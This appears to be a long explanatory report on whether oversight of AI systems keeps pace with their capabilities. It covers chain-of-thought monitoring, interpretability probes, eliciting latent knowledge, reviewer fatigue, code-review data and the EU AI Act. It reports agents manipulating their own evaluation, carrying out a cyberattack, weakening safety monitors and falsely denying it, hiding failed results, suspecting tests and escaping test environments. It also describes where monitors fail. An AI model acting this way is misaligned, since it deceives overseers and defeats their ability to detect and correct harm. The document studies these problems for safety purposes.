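The November update gives an early hint that models' skill at oversight may not grow along with their other capabilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is oversight work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even as their time horizons on tasks with checkable answers kept growing. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software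 can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm or hard to define. Overseers need the most help with such work, so the usual training may improve the systems under oversight faster than their overseers.

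## Can an overseer read a system's reasoning and internals?

An overseer who can't judge an answer may still learn something from how the system reached it. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can record the numbers a model computes while working. Either record could help an overseer check work that has no known correct answer, if someone can interpret it.

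### Observability

In control theory, a system is observable if you can work out its internal state from its outputs. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea for linear systems in 1960. Suppose a car has two internal variables, its speed v and the fraction w of its brake pads that is left. The only output, y, is the speedometer reading, and u is the push from the engine:

v(t+1) = 0.9 v(t) + u(t)

w(t+1) = w(t)

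y(t) = v(t)

If the car is doing 100 km/h and u stays at 10, the speedometer stays at 100 whether the brake pads are new (w = 1) or nearly gone (w = 0.1). Because w never affects the output, an observer can't work it out from the speedometer, however long they watch or whatever they calculate.

The driver could fit a sensor to the pads, which adds an output, or press the brake. If braking reduces the speed by 20w and the reading falls from 100 to 82, then w is 0.9. A variable can therefore be observable without being measured directly, as long as it affects something that is measured.

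Some of an AI system's internal states may be like worn brake pads, which can go unnoticed in ordinary driving but matter in an emergency. An agent that follows the rules because it has recognised a test may produce exactly the same work as one that would follow them anyway. Its written reasoning or internal activity could reveal the difference, much as a sensor reveals wear on the pads. Under the Touchette–Lloyd bound, a new output can raise the limit on what an overseer could achieve, but the overseer still has to use it.

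How much a system's reasoning and internals add to the evidence from its actions depends on the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough on their own. But if a model does badly at safety research, its actions alone can't conclusively show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

### Monitoring written reasoning

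A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers can use a monitor, usually another AI model, to read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

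OpenAI compares three monitors that all see the task. One also reads the chain of thought, another reads the model's actions and outputs, and the third reads everything. OpenAI uses the third kind on Astra in production. In its tests, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether it tried to game its reward. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

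Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. But Astra was harder to monitor from its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. It could also do far more without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of tasks Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

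Astra's actions, however, were easier to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned and released it. But OpenAI warns that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) write that monitoring a model's reasoning depends on a chain of five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, the reasoning must reflect the model's actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour expressed in it, and reading it must add information beyond what the model's actions show. They found signs of declining monitorability at OpenAI,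 Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google, for instance, called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

Davies and Bearman propose one indicator for each of the five conditions. Together, the three companies have reported all five indicators, but no single company has reported them all. Outsiders also struggle to compare the companies, because each relies largely on its own private tests.

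### Why the text may not reflect the computation

A chain of thought can be readable and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is B, and checking whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a March 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models, found that when the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the final answer omitted the hint 55.4% of the time. Reading the reasoning therefore reveals much that the answer leaves out, but in 11.8% of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

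A common explanation for misleading written reasoning is that the model settles on an answer internally and then writes a justification for it. If so, monitoring should be more reliable on problems too hard to solve without writing out the steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models and found monitoring failures at all three levels of necessity it examined. One possible reason is that only part of the work needs to be written down. Suppose a model needs several lines of arithmetic to value a company, but picks an optimistic growth rate because the client seems to want a high price. The arithmetic could be necessary and correct without showing why the model chose that rate.

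The same paper notes that monitors reliably caught models gaming coding tests in earlier work, but that results for detecting deliberate underperformance are mixed. It concludes that researchers can't yet reliably predict which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor will catch.

Training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A developer who uses a monitor's alarms as a training signal may therefore make the monitor less effective. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can also make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

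Developers could instead ask models to report their own misbehaviour as it happens. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools for alerting an AI or human monitor, then looked for flattery, bias and gaming of rewards. None of the models reported a high-severity case, even when pressed harder to use the tools.

### Translating internal activity into text

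A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in the activations. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it.

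A probe finds only what its designers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a more open-ended tool from Anthropic. It uses two further language models, which start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it.
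2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

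where E means an average over many activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The remainder may still matter to an overseer, because a feature that accounts for little of the variance could determine whether the model deceives someone.

A good score also doesn't prove that the English is true, because the two models could in principle develop a private code in which "rabbit" means something unrelated to rabbits. To guard against this, the researchers first train both models on ordinary text summaries, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language.

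The researchers also checked some descriptions by other means. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description suggested that it was already planning to end the couplet on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activity. About half the time, the couplet changed accordingly. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

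The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what a model believes in the same way.

This matters for one of the tool's most useful applications, finding signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these signs more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. That is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but it doesn't establish that any particular reading is correct.

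A model's hidden awareness that it is being tested can invalidate a safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but the measured rate rose to about 8% when researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

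In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

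One reason was that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

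An imperfect detector can be useful without being safe to rely on. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's actions is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. People then have to review only 1,089 actions instead of 100,000. But about eleven in twelve flagged actions are harmless, so automatically blocking them all would stop a lot of good work, and the detector would still miss ten harmful actions.

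### Getting a model to report what it knows

People could train a model to answer questions about what it knows, instead of interpreting its activity themselves. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty of doing this in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and leave something in front of the camera that makes the picture look normal. The AI might represent the theft internally, but the people would see nothing wrong.

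Suppose overseers ask a model whether a diamond is still in its place. The model internally represents the diamond as gone, but the evidence available to the overseers suggests it is still there. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two ways the model might have learned to answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, so it says no. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence, so it says yes.

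People can train the model only on cases where they think they know the answer. If they are right in all of those cases, both kinds of model give the same answers, so training does not favour either. If they are sometimes wrong, training favours the human simulator, as it favoured the model that predicted the official's verdicts on tram reports.

A capable model may represent the world in concepts that are hard to put into human terms. This could make simulating a person easier than translation, so developers can't count on training to find translation first.

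Researchers have since shown that models often contain correct information that they don't report:

- In 2022, Collin Burns and others found patterns in models' activations that tracked whether statements were true, without using labels that said which ones were. *Split Personality Training*, a February 2026 paper that trains a model to reveal such information through an alternate persona, also cites work in which simple probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong.
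- *MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability tools, and identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was incorrect or evasive.
- Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The methods that best helped an AI auditor guess the secrets didn't read activations at all. They had the model complete a reply that the auditor had begun.

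In these tests, the researchers could check the results against answers or secrets they already knew, but the people watching the vault can't. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might have found what the model itself believes, or its estimate of what a well-informed person would say. The two differ only where well-informed people are wrong, which is where an overseer most needs help. Existing methods can recover some of what a model knows, but nobody has shown that they would still work on questions that no person can answer.

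### Information the overseer can't interpret

Extra information can make a real overseer worse off, because the overseer has limited time and can misread it. In theory, an ideal overseer wouldn't have this problem, because it could always ignore the information. In OpenAI's tests, monitors sometimes flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's innocent work because its chain of thought mentioned shortcuts that it had tried and then undone. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a study in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. How much seeing the model's reasoning helped them depended heavily on how capable they were.

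If a model has 100 layers with 10,000 activations in each, a 500-word answer produces at least 500 million numbers. A translator that makes activations readable discards most of this information, so the overseer depends on what it keeps.

This only moves the problem from the system to the translator if the overseer can't check the translator any better. In Anthropic's tool, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes and may share that model's blind spots, as AI overseers often do. If the verbaliser reports that the model believes the diamond is safe, people may be no better able to judge that report than the model's own answer.

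A simpler interpreter is easier to study. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses a single fixed linear calculation at each layer to list the concepts a model is representing. It can give spurious readings, but unlike a language model, it can't make up a plausible explanation for them. However, it produces only a list of words, which the overseer has to interpret.

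An overseer can also use a complicated interpreter as a source of leads. Once the descriptions of the Russian reply had led researchers to the faulty training examples, they could read the examples themselves and no longer had to trust the tool. Checking a lead this way is much harder when it concerns what a model intends to do in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

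## Are human overseers keeping up in practice?

People usually supervise AI systems alongside other work, and they run out of time and attention long before they have examined all the evidence. The best measurements of this come from software development, where reviews leave a record.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job can leave people with only the part they are least prepared for. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant adjusts the valves by hand every day. The company then installs a controller that handles ordinary situations, and asks the operator to watch it and take over if it fails. Failures will be rare and mostly happen in unusual conditions, which are the hardest to handle. When one happens, the operator may not have adjusted a valve for two years or know what the controller has been doing for the past hour.

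When an automatic controller runs a plant, the operator loses the skill that came from practice and the awareness of the plant that came from running it. This can happen even if the controller is a very simple machine, no more capable than the operator. Similarly, an engineer who has spent a year approving an AI agent's changes to a payment system may know less about that system than when they wrote the code themselves.

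### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a morning may stop reading them. This is known as approval fatigue, and it isn't simply laziness. If one request in a thousand is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the user has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one.

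Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's point to AI agents. They argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper reviews other people's studies and has no new data. Those studies support some of its claims much better than others.

There is good evidence that overseers take shortcuts. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

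The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links AI use to less critical thinking, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. But writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and reduced brain connectivity doesn't show that someone has become worse at finding errors. Other evidence comes from developers who say they find the work dull or feel distant from the code. A direct test would compare how many errors the same overseers catch before and after a year of supervising agents.

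Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed plans, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more such plans. Nobody has shown this loop happening with agents in everyday use, but the students accepted more wrong programs from a model after it was trained with RLHF, which shows that training can increase mistaken approvals.

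Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. They explain why overseeing agents is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it better with training and more time.

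Among other remedies, they suggest that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, review a finished batch of work instead of approving each step, or regularly do the work without AI. Companies could also plant known errors in an agent's output. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors in January and only 9 of 20 in June, the company has direct evidence that its reviews are getting worse, and can give people a break or retrain them. But planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge staff.

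### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The doubling applies to the 564 developers active in at least three months.

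| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People more than doubled the number they reviewed, from about 89 to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

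The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about the quality of review. Developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, so this measure misses security flaws that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues note that the share can also stay low just because the total number of changes is growing. The number of reversals per developer rose an estimated 1.4-fold.

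Developers can also fix a fault without reversing the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell how many of these fixes were for old faults and how many for new ones introduced by AI. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

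An approval without a comment is ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, people were no less likely to review the AI-written ones. They wrote about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to accept them after the first review. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have approved AI-written code without scrutiny. The fall in human review seems to have come from the total volume of changes and from the company's decision to rely more on AI review, including automatic approval of some changes.

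This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and strong pressure to use them, so it may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues looked at 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before agents were in use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most evidence of automation. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, so AI agents can't explain all of the difference.

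Anthropic has reported that managing and checking agents grew from 10% to 22% of its staff's agent sessions in six months. This increase doesn't show whether people are catching more mistakes. The share could have grown because staff were checking more carefully, the agents needed more correction, or each person was running more agents.

None of these measurements includes the most important number, the share of serious faults that reviewers find. Planting errors for reviewers to find could provide an estimate.

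### AI monitors with people behind them

AI companies have the same shortage of reviewers on a larger scale. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), from the German site ai-monitor, gives figures from a letter that AISI's directors sent to the British prime minister in November 2026. According to these figures, each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent the whole day checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it, down from two hours.

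Companies therefore have AI systems read the agents' records first, and people review only cases that those systems flag. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor there flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

How much reviewers could learn from those 50 transcripts depends on how Anthropic chose them. Most flagged transcripts are probably harmless, as in the earlier example where eleven in twelve alarms were false. If another automatic check had ranked the flagged transcripts correctly and reviewers read the worst 50, they could have seen everything important. A random sample of 50 would be much less informative. Even if 6,000 of the 100,000 transcripts were serious, it would have almost a one-in-twenty chance of containing none of them.

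People who read only flagged transcripts also can't catch what the monitor misses. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor, using transcripts with known safety violations. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations, and 51% when it could also see the other model's chain of thought. If it were the only monitor, human reviewers would see at most 81% of the violations in the first case and 49% in the second.

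In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning. The two sets of tests used different models and cases, so they don't strictly contradict each other. One possible explanation for AISI's result is that the monitor accepted plausible excuses in the reasoning. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that giving a monitor more information will improve it.

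Astra also hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of AISI's test runs, it suspected that it was being tested, so it may have behaved differently in those runs than it does in ordinary work. Companies can add other safeguards, including monitors that read a model's internal activity, but these help only if they catch cases that the first monitor misses.

### What got past overseers in 2026

Several failures in 2026 happened outside laboratory tests. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. OpenAI had published 19 such cases involving its own agents by mid-October, according to Fortune.

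In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ai-monitor reports that OpenAI discovered this only when Hugging Face told it about the break-in. This was what Conant and Ashby call control by error, since OpenAI could still respond to the attack but found out too late to prevent it.

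In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. An overseer who relies on a monitor therefore also has to prevent agents from weakening it.

Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from the number of published incidents, because they don't know how many tasks the agents completed. The number also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, and it can rise because a company has become better at detecting or disclosing them. But the July attack shows that a leading company can fail to notice serious misbehaviour by hundreds of its own agents.

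Agents in large groups can also influence each other, as the coordination in July shows. An agent that sees another one cheat might copy the method, perhaps even after an overseer has rejected the result.

If so, an overseer who catches and rejects a cheat has dealt with only part of the damage. The overseer might also need to hide the attempt from other agents or restart any that saw it. This would make the timing of review more important and reviewing one agent at a time less effective.

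*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review, and warns that saturation can begin long before a failure gets through. So a company could go months without an incident even though its reviewers had stopped reading closely.

### Warnings from AISI and Christiano

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), conclude that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if development continues as it is now. They add that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and the conclusion appears in a transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

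They reason that AI systems are taking over AI research while becoming harder to monitor. Faisal reports that Anthropic estimated AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though nobody outside the company has audited that figure. De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that no known method ensures a model will consistently do what its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

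AISI's judgement deserves serious consideration because it has unusually good access to unreleased models and company data. But its conclusion is a forecast, and a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work doesn't show that they will fail. AISI also notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that progress could slow down or speed up.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, debate and iterated amplification, was more pessimistic that same month. He thinks that fixing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

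The overall odds could still be even or better. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and those chances were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would work. If they all depended on the same assumption, such as people being able to judge the final result, that chance could be as low as 40%. People would also have to recognise which approach worked and use it in time. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, which would leave people to judge whether it was right.

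He also worries that companies wouldn't notice if their systems started to go wrong, because their methods for assessing risk are probably not mature enough. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, and the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%. These are one expert's personal estimates, and they concern much more capable systems than those in the code review measurements.

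### The case that oversight is coping

The strongest case for optimism is that overseers can succeed without reading every line, as long as they keep serious failures rare and correct the rest. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled without more frequent reversals, and the figures imply that people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. AI reviewers checked many changes that people never saw. If they catch routine faults reliably, people can spend their time on changes that need human judgement. For some software, a formal proof can also replace much of the reading.

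Safeguards are also improving. According to digit.fyi, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Companies are publishing accounts of incidents, so others can learn from them. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies, such as rotating reviewers and planting errors, use existing methods.

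This case is persuasive for work where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, such as most changes to a website. Even there, it depends on AI reviewers being good at finding faults, which He and colleagues did not measure. The jailbreak result doesn't show that people can supervise 30,000 agents, because it tests how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, and the testers still got past every system.

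The evidence is much less reassuring where the first mistake can do serious damage. A low rate of reversals can't show that overseers would catch a rare attack. In July, the alarm came from outside the company. People are probably keeping up with much ordinary work, in that its visible quality hasn't collapsed, but they personally review a shrinking share of it. Nobody has good measurements of how often they would catch rarer, more dangerous failures.

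### What Article 14 requires of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to intervene in its operation or stop it.

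These duties don't apply yet, because the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The rules cover AI used as a safety component of certain products, as well as AI used in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so a coding agent at an ordinary software company may fall outside Article 14.

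Some of these requirements are realistic for a system that makes one recommendation at a time. A radiologist who has time to read a scan can form a view before looking at the AI's reading, compare the two and reject the AI's. The radiologist also keeps practising the skill the job requires. Fatigue and automation bias can still cause mistakes, but a hospital can give people more time and test them on cases with known answers.

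Agents make even the first requirement difficult to meet. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version with better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better at Anthropic. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An overseer who had learned the system's limits at Anthropic would have been badly prepared for what it did at the *Journal*.

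Knowing about automation bias doesn't make someone immune to it either, particularly after hundreds of routine approvals. And the power to stop a system is useful only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time during those five days in July, but it didn't know it needed to.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism, that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. The evidence supports both criticisms when one person has to supervise many fast agents. It doesn't show that people can't meet the requirements in slower work, or when an organisation limits what its agents can do and how many of them each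 person supervises. A regulator can't tell which situation a company is in from a stop button and a training certificate, but the share of planted errors that the company's overseers catch would be a good start.
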